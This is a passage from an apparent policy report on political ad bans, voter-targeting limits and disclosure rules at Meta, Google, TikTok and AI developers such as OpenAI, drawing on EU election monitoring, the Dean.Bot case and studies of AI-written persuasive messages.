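Meta's own wording may have contributed. In English, its policy applies to any ad by or about a candidate. Liberties noticed that the Hungarian version can be read as covering only ads that aim to influence the election, and that Meta's enforcement in Hungary seemed closer to this narrower rule. A loose translation could explain the difference. AI developers also publish their policies in many languages, and moderators will probably work from the version in their own language.

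Meta did act against the four anonymous pages, but this did not always stop their videos from running. One page ran 121 ads and had at least one active every day for 50 days, although Meta classed them all as political and repeatedly stopped individual ads. In 111 of the 116 cases where an ad ended, another for the same video began by the next day. Some of these may have been ordinary replacements, because the Ad Library does not always show whether an ad was removed or reached its scheduled end. In a clearer example, a video that Meta had just removed from one page ran on another for almost four weeks, reaching 76,831 accounts in a constituency with about 76,000 registered voters.

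Voltsichina and colleagues concluded that Meta treated each ad as a new case. Penalties didn't grow with repeat violations, so advertisers could treat removals as a routine part of doing business. Liberties found the same pattern with NEM and noted that it put advertisers who obeyed the ban at a disadvantage. An AI developer that refuses requests one at a time, without counting refusals per account, would repeat this mistake.

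Penalizing a whole account causes its own harm when the classification is wrong. The French magazine XXI's campaigns were halted after Meta's ban took effect, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. "Once the system flags one ad, it paralyzes the entire account," one person at the magazine explained. Meta apparently did not apply this kind of penalty to NEM.

### How the platforms responded to reports

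Political Capital and the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz reported suspected violations through an EU system that gives election monitors a direct line to platforms. Meta removed 73% of the 1,739 items that Political Capital reported, but only 61% of the ads among them. It removed 77% of the 86 links that Lakmusz reported. Meta usually responded within a day, and within an hour or two on election day.

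Google removed none of the 15 ads that Political Capital sent it, even though Meta had removed nearly identical ones. Fifteen ads are too few for a reliable removal rate, but Google also never replied in writing, which is a failing in itself because the monitors could not tell whether anyone there had looked at the ads. TikTok received a report about 105 accounts that Romanian researchers had identified as a coordinated network, and said it had found no current violations but did not describe its review.

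The monitors probably got better results than an ordinary user would. MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System*, on the Cypriot election of May 2026, found that direct contact between researchers, platforms and the Commission produced much faster responses than the standard reporting channels.

### Checking the advertiser

The Cypriot research also provides the best comparison between platforms. Carolan (2026) described it for Tech Policy Press in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*. Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou of the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO) used machine-learning tools to search the Meta, Google and TikTok ad libraries for the names of the parties and the 753 candidates on the official list, starting from the day the TTPA took full effect. They could not get the data they needed from X.

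At least 2,457 political ads ran on Meta's services, many of them bought through candidates' official accounts. Meta asked buyers whether an ad was political but did not check whether the buyer was a candidate. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. Meta removed fewer than 1% of the ads identified during the election while they were still running. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* traced more than 450 ads to five operations whose backers did not identify themselves.

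The researchers found one violator on Google, with 15 ads. They said Google had "substantially constrained" political advertisers by verifying the identity behind each account. However, Liberties found in Hungary that Google deletes ads from its public library when it removes them for violations, so a search may miss some that ran. Even so, 15 ads is far fewer than the thousands found on Meta, and identity checks are a plausible reason for the difference.

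The Hungarian cases suggest a limit to this method. Checking the account can stop a parliamentary candidate whose name is on an official list, but it is less useful against a government office that runs both political and ordinary public-information ads. Google knew that this kind of advertiser was paying for the tax ads, but still labeled them as beauty products. An AI developer that verifies its business customers could likewise expect to catch a registered campaign committee more easily than a ministry or trade association.

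TikTok enforced its much older ban poorly in Cyprus. The researchers found 887 political ads from 67 advertisers, spanning all 15 registered parties, but TikTok had removed only one in the first 220 days after the TTPA took full effect. It removed 631 ads within five days of meeting the researchers. Meta issued 687 takedown notices in the 30 hours after a similar meeting, 172 times its previous record for a day. Both companies could evidently act on these ads once someone found them. The project took two people about a month each.

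Before the Cypriot results appeared, TikTok had looked better than Meta. Arning's *To Ban or not to Ban?* summarized Liberties' view that TikTok had a broader definition of political advertising and enforced it more actively. Liberties also warned that TikTok's ad library was too poor to support firm conclusions. Its searches there for Orbán, Magyar and Magyar's party, TISZA, found nothing, and a search for Fidesz returned 29 ads, most of them hard to classify. The only documented Hungarian case was a candidate's video that reached over 200,000 users through the account of an association she had founded. The Cypriot count suggests that the lack of other cases was due more to the library's flaws than to TikTok's enforcement. The European Commission has opened formal proceedings against TikTok over its ban, partly because of Romania's annulled presidential election.

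Banned political ads have also run outside Hungary, and for advertisers other than a well-funded governing party. MedDMO's *Malta general election 2026* (2026) reported political ads that broke the platforms' own terms. In September 2026, almost a year after the withdrawal, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians' ads still running and noted that Meta rejected non-compliant ads once it was told about them. In Cyprus too, most removals came only after outsiders had found the ads.

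### Fewer ads and poorer records

Some of the activity moved elsewhere. Fidesz organized about 60,000 supporters in an online group called Fight Club to comment on and share its posts. It also set up local Facebook groups, and its politicians posted more often. Journalists at the news site Telex found around 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles liking Fidesz politicians' posts. Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026) described a milder version in Estonia, where parties are preparing for a parliamentary election. One party's secretary-general praised a colleague's gardening and cooking videos. He thought unpaid posts could work better than ads because ads risk becoming background noise.

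In Hungary, the substitutes only partly made up for the lost ads. Political Capital judged that Fidesz's supporter groups had a modest effect and said paid ads had given campaigns significantly broader reach. Liberties concluded in April 2026 that the withdrawal "did not reduce online attempts to influence voters", but its counts of prohibited ads cannot support this because it did not compare them with the total before the ban.

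The damage to the public record is clearer. Google removed seven years of European political ads from public view when it stopped running them. Such archives had let Irish researchers study two general elections and two presidential campaigns, among other things, according to The Irish Times. Meta still shows ads it has removed for violating its ban, but it publishes spending only for ads it has classed as political, so the public can learn less about a political ad that Meta misses than about one it catches.

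The ban also changed advertisers' incentive to declare political ads. Under the 2018 system, an advertiser who declared an ad political could run it, and the declaration put it in the archive. Under the ban, the platform rejects declared ads, so it largely removed the advertisers who had been willing to give their names. Any political ads that still run are ones that nobody declared or that the platform misjudged.

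The EU's own disclosure rules had not filled the gap. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) examined 65 campaigns that reported their own spending in the Dutch election of October 2025. Only 43 named the media channels they had used, and the biggest spender, at €2.4 million, was not among them. The Commission planned a central archive for April 2026 at the earliest, and that month Liberties was still urging it to build one quickly.

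AlgoSoc's article called the withdrawal a disaster less than a month after Meta's exit, a judgment that now looks too sweeping. The bans largely worked as a way to reduce paid political advertising, but they worked much less well as protection against anonymous or deceptive messages, because the ads that remained included many of the worst and outsiders had fewer means of tracing them. Google could have stopped selling political ads and kept the archive, so much of the lost transparency came from a separate decision. Liberties recommends that platforms with a ban keep a searchable record of the ads they reject or remove.

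### Political ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI's ban on political ads covers an ad business that is expanding to more countries. *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's Filipino-language notice about its ad trials, says the company planned in May to extend them to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. An OpenAI help page says no ads may appear near conversations about politics, and OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) says the company considers both the content and the context of a chat when placing ads.

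The two restrictions have different purposes. The ban stops a Senate candidate from buying an ad beside a conversation about soup recipes. The placement rule stops a bank's ad from appearing when a voter asks about a ballot measure on mortgages, because even an ordinary ad there could look like a comment on the answer.

OpenAI has one advantage over Meta and Google in the EU because it began with a ban. No campaign had built a fundraising operation on ChatGPT ads, and there was no archive to lose. But the policy may be temporary. OpenAI announced that it would not take political ads "this cycle", and it wrote on its help page that it does not "currently" allow them. In the meantime, the European experience suggests checking advertisers' identities at the start and publishing the ads that OpenAI removes, so that others can test the ban. The ad ban has a good chance of working because OpenAI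 controls which ads appear in ChatGPT, but its ban on campaign messaging is less likely to work.

### Dean.Bot

The best-known attempt to enforce that ban came in January 2024, when OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot for presidential candidate Dean Phillips that talked with voters in real time on its own website. A super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate independently, had hired the start-up Delphi to build the bot on ChatGPT. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* reported that the super PAC had received $1 million from the investor Bill Ackman. One of the super PAC's two founders, Matt Krisiloff, had been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

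The bot told visitors that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips, according to NY1 (2024), but this notice did not exempt it from OpenAI's rule against campaigning. NY1 described the case as the first known one in which OpenAI had restricted the use of AI in a campaign. In a statement carried by Rappler, OpenAI accused the developer of "knowingly violating" its rules. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed that the rules allowed the bot.

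Delphi's next steps matter more for displacement. AI News reported that Delphi first removed ChatGPT from the bot and kept the bot running with open-source tools. The bot went offline that Friday night, after OpenAI intervened. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* added that the super PAC would reportedly try again with an open-source alternative.

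Replacing the model was evidently quick, even with the technology of early 2024. The bot still closed, and OpenAI's power over the vendor, Delphi, is a likely reason. Delphi sold chatbots imitating many kinds of people, and losing access to OpenAI's models could have hurt it far more than losing one political client. A super PAC that hired its own programmer would have had less to fear. One case cannot establish how often either outcome occurs, but it suggests that a ban can be more effective against a vendor with other customers than against a campaign working alone.

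### Switching to another model

After a ban, campaigns should generally find it easier to switch models than ad platforms. A campaign that loses access to Facebook ads loses an audience that it cannot easily buy elsewhere, as the difference between NEM's promoted and unpromoted videos suggests. A campaign that loses access to ChatGPT can use Anthropic's or Google's models, since both companies allow honest campaign writing. An open-weight model on a rented server would also often be good enough, since a fundraising email doesn't require the most capable model.

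Vendors make switching even easier. A company that sells texting software to campaigns can connect it to several models and change from one to another without its customers noticing. If OpenAI refuses the work, the vendor may send the same texts the next day using another developer's model. But a vendor that depends heavily on one developer, as Delphi may have, has a strong reason to comply.

A school board candidate with two volunteers, however, is unlikely to set up an open-weight model and may not know which services allow campaign use. If the chatbot they already pay for refuses to write an email, some volunteers will try a competitor and others will write it themselves. The ban would then most affect the campaigns least able to send mass email. Who Targets Me made a similar complaint about the effect of the EU ad bans on local candidates.

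A ban also burdens honest users more. A campaign worker who tells ChatGPT that an email is for 8,000 voters gives it a reason to refuse, while one who uses the marketing-email workaround that Eric Wilson described may get a draft. As with declared ads in the EU, a developer can easily measure the departure of users who disclose their purpose and may mistake it for success.

A developer also loses information when campaigns leave. OpenAI's investigators can look for influence operations only among people who use its services, and no one has to keep logs when someone runs an open-weight model privately. The public loses less than it did when Google closed its archive, since no AI developer publishes its customers' conversations. The loss falls mainly on investigators, who would have fewer normal campaigns to compare with suspicious accounts and fewer chances to notice when an honest campaign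 starts using fake personas.

Nobody has measured how much of this happens. Political Capital could count prohibited ads because it had access to Meta's ad library, but outside researchers have no similar access to requests to a model. OpenAI could provide some of the evidence by publishing how many campaign requests it refuses, how many come from vendors, and how many of those accounts then stop using its services.

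## Restricting voter targeting

A company can also accept political messages but limit how narrowly campaigns may target them. When Twitter announced its ban in 2019, Ellen Weintraub, then chair of the US Federal Election Commission, urged platforms to limit targeting instead, so that "a broad public can hear the speech and respond". An ad shown to only 3,000 carefully chosen people may never reach an opponent or a journalist who could answer it.

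Targeting also relies partly on guesses about users' politics, religion or health, which many people consider private. A message fitted to one person may be unusually persuasive. Campaigns can also use targeting to discourage voting. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) cites reporting that the Trump campaign aimed "major voter suppression operations" at young women and Black voters in 2016. A rule that helps with one of these problems may do nothing for the others, so its drafters should decide which one it is meant to solve.

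### Google's short list and Meta's deletions

Until January 2020, Google let verified US political advertisers target people using public voter records or a general political leaning (left, right or independent). Google replaced these options with age, gender and postal code, a change it announced in *An update on our political ads policy*. The company compared the new limits to long-standing practice in television, radio and print, and expected more people to see and discuss each ad. It acknowledged that campaigns could still target direct mail more narrowly.

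The current rule, in Google's *Political content*, is much the same. It also stops advertisers from targeting a radius around a location, such as a church or a union hall. Campaigns may still choose the websites, videos, topics and keywords that their ads appear with. They can therefore still sort voters by politics to some extent, since a campaign can advertise on a conservative commentator's videos, and a postal code can reveal a good deal about how its residents vote. But anyone who watches the video may see the ad, which is closer to what Weintraub wanted.

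Unlike Google, which listed the targeting options it would allow, Meta removed options it considered sensitive. Chen (2021) announced in *Updating Meta’s Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* that all advertisers would lose interest categories about health, race, religion and sexual orientation, along with "political beliefs, social issues, causes, organizations, and figures". Most existing campaigns could keep using the old categories until March 17.

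The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind* (2022) compared the targeting options before and after the change and found that close substitutes remained. Facebook had removed "Tea Party Patriots" but not "Tea party". It had also removed "Fox News Channel" but left "Judge Jeanine Piro", the name of a Fox presenter, and 86% of the users tagged with an interest in her had also had the Fox tag. The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, used the Piro category for an ad mocking Anthony Fauci. Facebook quietly removed several of the substitutes after The Markup asked about them.

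The deletions also inconvenienced advertisers few people would want to stop. A medical research group recruiting gay and bisexual men for studies had to switch from targeting "LGBT culture" to targeting "RuPaul's Drag Race". Its recruitment held steady, and its consultant told The Markup that the change had only let Facebook say it no longer allowed such targeting.

Uploaded lists mattered more to campaigns than any substitute category. NDTV reported that after the change, advertisers could still use their own customer lists and reach people who resembled those on them. *Facebook to Limit Ad Targeting for ‘Sensitive’ Characteristics* (2021), from the US privacy group EPIC, criticized Meta for still letting advertisers target people who had already engaged with them. A party with a voter file can upload a list of, for example, registered Republicans over 60 who skipped the last midterm, so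 it doesn't need Facebook to guess who is conservative. Meta's change probably had little effect on such a party and a larger effect on a new group without a list.

### Consent in the EU

In the European Union, the TTPA lets an organization use personal data to target online political ads only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the organization may not profile people using especially sensitive data, which includes political opinions, religion, health and ethnic origin. It also may not target anyone it knows to be at least a year below voting age. These rules would bar an organization from targeting ads with a list bought from a data broker, because it did not collect the data from the people listed, or with scores of voters' likely party, because those involve profiling by political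 opinion.

The regulation exempts newsletters and similar messages that parties and other nonprofits send to their members, former members and subscribers. Under this exemption, a party with 50,000 subscribers can send them all the same newsletter. The exemption no longer applies if the party has an AI model write 20 versions and uses personal data to choose which one each subscriber gets.

Unlike Google's and Meta's limits, the TTPA also covers the platform's own automated choices about who sees an ad. Viewers must be able to learn which groups the ad targeted, what kinds of data the targeting used and whether an AI system was involved.

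Other EU laws overlap with these rules. The Digital Services Act bars platforms from showing ads based on profiling with sensitive data, even where the general privacy law, the GDPR, would allow it, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The GDPR itself has been slow to affect campaigns. According to *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting* (Rijo, 2026), four German parties violated the GDPR with 2021 ads aimed at people's political interests. The decisions are dated September 24, 2026, five years after the ads ran, and a fifth case, against the far-right AfD, is still open.

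The TTPA's targeting rules have not really been tested on the largest platforms, because Meta and Google stopped selling political ads in the EU. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the platforms would probably have stayed if the regulation had covered only transparency and advertiser verification. Meta's complaint about the limits on targeting and delivery supports this, though a company has reasons to blame the rule it most dislikes. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a November 4 meeting between Commissioner Michael McGrath and interested parties, partly to make compliance easier. The platforms' withdrawal suggests that a strict enough limit on targeting can have the effect of a ban on political ads.

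### Delivery sorts voters too

Even if a campaign targets a whole state, the platform decides which residents see the ad. The auction favors users the platform expects to respond, and people tend to respond to politicians they already like. Ali and colleagues spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads in 2019 to measure how much this affected who saw them.

Facebook did not tell advertisers which party an ad's viewers belonged to, but it did report where they were. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records to upload lists containing only Democrats from one half of the state's media markets and only Republicans from the other half, so that a viewer's location revealed their party. They also made lists with the halves swapped. They showed the people on these lists an ad for Bernie Sanders, an ad for Donald Trump and a neutral ad encouraging voting, at the same time and with the same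 budget. Democrats made up about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad, 39% of those who saw the Trump ad and 47% of those who saw the neutral one.

Users' reactions might have caused the difference, so the researchers made three ads that looked identical and led users to the same voter-information page. When Facebook's software inspected the links, however, it received a copy of Trump's website for one ad, a copy of Sanders's for another and a neutral page for the third. The skew persisted, and reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much with the ad Facebook associated with Sanders as with the one it associated with Trump. In a week-long test with near-copies of real campaign ads, reaching a thousand liberals cost $21 with the Sanders ad and over $40 with the Trump ad.

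These were the researchers' own small campaigns, and Meta may have changed its system in the seven years since. The skew was weaker with larger audiences, and it did not appear among people who had donated to campaigns, perhaps because Facebook had too little information about them. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who limits targeting so that more people see each ad. Google can stop a candidate from choosing only conservatives, but if its delivery works as Facebook's did, most of the candidate's ads may still go to conservatives. Ali and colleagues pointed out that a broad audience can increase the platform's influence, because the platform has more people to choose from. They suggested that platforms turn off this optimization for political ads, or at least let advertisers do so. They still thought limits on targeting were valuable for privacy.

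### How much targeting adds

If the aim is to prevent undue persuasion, the case for restricting targeting depends on how much better a targeted message works than a good message sent to everyone. Ben Tappin and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They tested policy ads on Americans and used machine learning to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person. In new survey experiments, they then compared ads chosen this way with the ad that had done best overall and with ads chosen at random. When all the ads concerned the same policy, targeting outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70% or more.

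Microtargeting's advantage came mainly from the immigration policy, one of the two policies tested. According to the summary in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), only microtargeting clearly shifted opinion on that policy, whereas even randomly chosen messages shifted opinion on a universal basic income. Tappin and colleagues also found no further gain from choosing ads by more than one personal characteristic.

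Language models made it possible to write a new message for each person. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts built an application that put participants' own descriptions of their demographics and politics into a request to OpenAI's GPT-4. The experiment covered four issues, including digital privacy, and had 8,587 participants. Some read a message tailored to them, some read one tailored to the wrong characteristics, and others read GPT-4's best general message. The correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the general ones by 6.20, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Argyle and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that AI messages generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but that tailored messages were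 not demonstrably better than a single generic one.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers personalized the models in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations that included such information and nine demographic and political details. In the third method, a separate model used the same data to pick the most promising reply.

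On average, personalization added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the 8.34 that it achieved when told only to be as persuasive as possible. The gain from personalization was therefore real but small, and a campaign would have done better to ask for more facts. (The 0.43 points are an average shift in agreement, so they don't mean that 0.43% of people changed sides.)

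A more recent comparison of leading models is harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants changed their views more in conversations where the model tailored its message or asked personal questions. But calls to action were associated with these changes more than four times as strongly as tailored messages were. These are also correlations, and people who were open to persuasion may simply have told the model more about themselves.

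### Why the findings differ

Studies that match messages to personality have found more evidence that targeting works. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Simchon and colleagues estimated that an ad matched to the reader's personality would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000 than one with a typical mismatch. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale. Someone can find an ad persuasive without changing their opinion. For this reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a paper on hidden adaptation by chatbots, treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

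A tailored ad will also look better when compared with an ad written for a different personality than with the best ad for everyone, which is what a campaign without targeting would use. The studies also differ in what they tailored messages to. *Tailored to you* (2026) contrasts Hackenburg and colleagues' use of demographics and initial attitudes with other work on psychological profiles.

Another likely reason is that Tappin and colleagues knew from their trials how different people had responded to each ad, while GPT-4 had to predict what a 45-year-old moderate would find convincing. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics that their result was not conclusive. They noted that they had tested one model with one prompting approach and that their findings might be a lower bound.

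A large campaign can combine the two methods by having a model write a hundred ads and then testing which ones work on whom, so the experiments with tailored AI messages may underestimate what it could achieve. But Tappin and colleagues' study suggests that targeting by a single characteristic could produce most of the benefit, and Google's rule still permits targeting by age and gender.

The effect is hard to measure on a real platform because the platform's algorithms influence who sees each ad. Ali and colleagues described an earlier Facebook experiment in which ads matched to personality got more clicks. Critics of the experiment replied that Facebook's own optimization could have distorted the comparison, for example by showing the matched and unmatched ads to different people.

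The survey experiments measured opinions, but LaChapelle and Tucker (2023) noted in *Generative AI in Political Advertising* that most digital campaigning tries to get existing supporters to donate or vote. Targeting may well help more with that, if only because asking opponents for donations wastes money. The evidence gives weak support to a targeting limit meant only to prevent persuasion, and it has little bearing on privacy or voter suppression.

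### Targeting rules for AI models

OpenAI prohibits campaign messages for segments of voters and does not let campaigns use its models to decide who should get which message. It also restricts profiling people or inferring their sensitive attributes, whether or not the purpose is political. But a campaign may use OpenAI's models to analyze data for trends, so it could learn that suburban women over 60 worry most about drug prices and then choose the message for them itself.

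Anthropic prohibited voter and campaign targeting from September 2025 until November 12, 2026, when it dropped the rule in a new policy. Google limits election ads, but its prohibited-use policy for its models has no equivalent limits.

Whatever the wording, a campaign can avoid these rules by keeping the voter list to itself and asking the model only for text.

### Twenty segments and five issues

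Suppose a campaign for the US House has a file of 100,000 voters. It divides them into four age groups and five kinds of voting history, which makes 20 segments of about 5,000 people each. It also has five issues to talk about: drug prices, schools, taxes, crime and roads. Its polling suggests which issue each segment cares about most.

The campaign could ask a model for a message on every issue for every segment, 100 in all. Its requests would describe voters in terms such as "retired Democrats who skipped the last midterm". Such requests would plainly break OpenAI's rule, and OpenAI would have the evidence in its records.

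Or the campaign could ask for only five messages, one per issue, and match them to the segments in a spreadsheet. There are 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, ways to assign five messages to 20 segments, and the developer can't tell from the text which one the campaign chose. A candidate preparing for a debate could also ask for five short statements on five issues. If the campaign wants more variety, it can ask for four versions of each statement in different tones. The developer would then see 20 texts and might reasonably assume the user wanted a choice of drafts.

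The campaign now has to reach the voters. Google would let it target the four age groups but not the five kinds of voting history. On Facebook, it could upload 20 lists and run a different ad for each. It could also text the messages through a vendor, without using an ad platform.

| Step | Can the ad platform see it? | Can the AI developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the voter file into 20 segments | No | No, if the campaign does it in a spreadsheet |
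| Choosing an issue for each segment | No | Only if the campaign asks the model |
| Drafting the messages | No | Yes |
| Editing and choosing the final versions | Only the finished ads | Only edits made with the model |
| Uploading 20 lists to Facebook with an ad for each | Yes, but not necessarily the reason for each grouping | No |
| Deciding who on each list sees the ad | Yes, because the platform does this | No |
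| Sending the messages through a texting vendor | No | No, unless the model is connected to the vendor's service |
| Comparing the results and revising the messages | Yes, for results on the platform | Only if the campaign shares them with the model |

The targeting takes place in the first two steps, which neither company sees. Google can still enforce its rule when the campaign selects an audience, but an AI developer with a general ban on targeting will mainly catch campaigns that describe their audiences openly. Anthropic's old rule would have prohibited the spreadsheet method if it covered such segments, but the conversation would have contained no sign of a violation. That makes removing the rule easier to defend.

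A developer can still write a narrower rule covering activity that appears in its own records. It could refuse to infer individual voters' religion or health from a voter file, or to rank named voters by how easily a campaign might discourage them from voting. The reasons for such a rule are privacy and voter protection, which apply regardless of how much tailoring adds to persuasion. The rule is also easier to enforce because the campaign has to give the model the data.

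LaChapelle and Tucker warned that a model writing for many groups might take different positions or invent promises without the campaign noticing. For example, one message might promise homeowners a cut in property taxes while another promises parents that the same taxes will pay for new classrooms. A developer could have its model point out such contradictions whenever it writes several versions of a message, even without information about who will receive them.

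Developers can see more of a campaign's targeting when it uses a chatbot or an agent. A campaign chatbot can tailor its answers without a voter list by asking visitors about their jobs and children, and those conversations pass through the developer's systems. If an agent divides the voters, writes the messages and sends them, the developer would have a record of almost every step in the table, which is enough to enforce a targeting rule.

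## Requiring labels and public records

Unlike bans and targeting limits, which stop some political messages, a disclosure rule lets the message run and gives the public information about it. Platforms and lawmakers have asked for three kinds of information: who paid for an ad, whether AI helped make it, and a copy of the ad in a searchable archive. An ad can meet one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, a super PAC could put its registered name on an AI-made video without mentioning AI, or label the video as AI-made without saying who paid for it. Archives exist because neither disclosure helps a journalist who never sees the ad.

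### What Facebook's library revealed

An entry in Facebook's ad library shows the ad, the page that ran it, the payer's name, the dates, and rough ranges for spending and views. It also breaks down the audience by place and demographic group, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). Since 2022 Facebook has included a summary of each political advertiser's targeting choices, but researchers cannot download it through the official API. NYU Tandon's *Researchers report widespread disclosure violations in political advertising on Facebook* noted that Google's early archive left out issue ads and Twitter's listed only a few hundred advertisers, compared with 126,000 pages in Facebook's.

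In *A Security Analysis of the Facebook Ad Library*, Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy collected almost 3.7 million ads from the library's first year, on which advertisers had spent about $625 million. They searched for groups of pages that ran nearly identical ads under different payer names. Many groups had an innocent explanation, such as 46 state pages of AARP, the retirees' association. But 16 groups looked like networks of fake communities, and together they had spent about $4 million.

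One network had 23 pages, with names such as "Our Part Of Ohio" and "Union Patriots". The pages first posted mostly nonpolitical material for the people they claimed to represent, then added liberal political content, often on several pages at once. Each page named only itself as the payer. The network spent $163,539, and its ads got about six times as many views per person in Iowa as nationwide. Someone who saw one ad would have had no reason to suspect a network, but researchers could find it because the archive let them compare ads from all the pages.

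The library also made possible *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), in which Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues at New York University and KU Leuven examined Facebook's mistakes in classifying ads. *Facebook Political Ads And Accountability* (2020) found that outside groups ran the most negative ads, especially when they hid their donors.

### Payers who stayed anonymous

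In Edelson and colleagues' data, 54.6% of pages never named a payer, but these pages accounted for only 2.4% of spending. Together with pages that named a payer only some of the time, they spent at least $37 million on ads that didn't name one. Facebook had caught these ads after they started running, stopped them and put them in the library with the payer's name left blank. Outsiders could not count the political ads that Facebook never caught.

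Even when advertisers filled in the payer's name, Facebook did little to check it. In a sample of 330 names, the researchers judged that 1% were not real attempts to identify anyone, such as "the admins", and another 2% were obscure acronyms. Those shares are small, but a false name can look legitimate. After the researchers raised the problem with Facebook, a Vice reporter ran ads that falsely named US Senate candidates as the payers. Honest advertisers also caused confusion by spelling payers' names inconsistently, on pages with $61 million in spending.

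Edelson and colleagues recommended using official identifiers, such as the number that the Federal Election Commission gives each committee, and noted that Google already used them. A number would solve the spelling problem and make impersonation harder, but it would not show who funds a group with a bland name. The researchers found 19 clusters of pages that promoted corporate interests without disclosing the company behind them.

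The archive also needed outside checks. Facebook restored 46,210 missing ads after the researchers reported them. During a later partial outage, 40% of the archive's ads were inaccessible. Facebook did not announce the outage, so researchers had to discover it themselves.

### AI labels on Google and Meta

Google began requiring AI disclosures on election ads in November 2023, and Meta followed for political and social-issue ads in January 2024. Both rules cover realistic images, video and audio, such as those depicting a real person saying something they never said or an event that never happened. They exempt minor edits such as cropping. Neither covers text, so an ad doesn't need a label if a model wrote the entire script and a human actor reads it on camera. Both rules depend mainly on the advertiser to declare the AI content.

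Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, described how little these labels helped researchers in 2024. Their team wanted to build a database of AI use in political communication. Meta and Google showed the labels to users but left them out of the downloadable data, so assistants had to look through the ads for a small gray line reading "digitally created". The team also asked political consultants for examples but received very few. It collected only 71 examples from all sources, many of them already covered in the national news.

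Brennen and colleagues proposed adding a yes-or-no field for AI use to each ad's record. This would be easy for the platforms, since they already collect the information, and anyone could then count the labeled ads. It would not identify ads whose sponsors did not disclose using AI.

### State laws and the courts

No federal law regulates AI in political ads. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed some kind of law on the subject, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) gave 29 in August, and Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* reported a count of 31 by the advocacy group Public Citizen. The counts probably differ because the sources included different laws.

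Most of the state laws require a disclaimer, and Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata. Texas and Maryland prohibit realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters, while Montana and Virginia let people sue over the unauthorized use of their likeness. Candidates depicted in an unlawful ad can usually sue its sponsor, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law.

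*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) reports that nearly all the disclosure laws target "materially deceptive" content, and that most apply only for 30 to 120 days before an election. A campaign normally doesn't have to disclose that it used AI to make an image that isn't deceptive, such as a sunrise over a cornfield. California is stricter with political committees, and its required label reads "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

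Courts have struck down several laws that went further. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content and allowed satire only with a label. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged it. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law, partly because the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video and would have filled Kohls's screen. The judge struck the law down in August 2025. The same month he rejected another California law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what users post. A court also overturned Hawaii's law, and Wiley's guide attributes the First Amendment problem in both states to the lack of an exemption for satire.

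These rulings restrict what a government can require. A platform or an AI developer can still adopt similar rules for its own service, but a label that drowns out a joke would be open to the same objection there.

Enforcement has barely begun. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who had run for Congress, broke the state's 2024 disclosure law with videos he posted during his primary campaign. He had already lost by then, so a penalty might deter future candidates but would come too late to inform the voters who had seen the videos.

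### The ads that researchers could find

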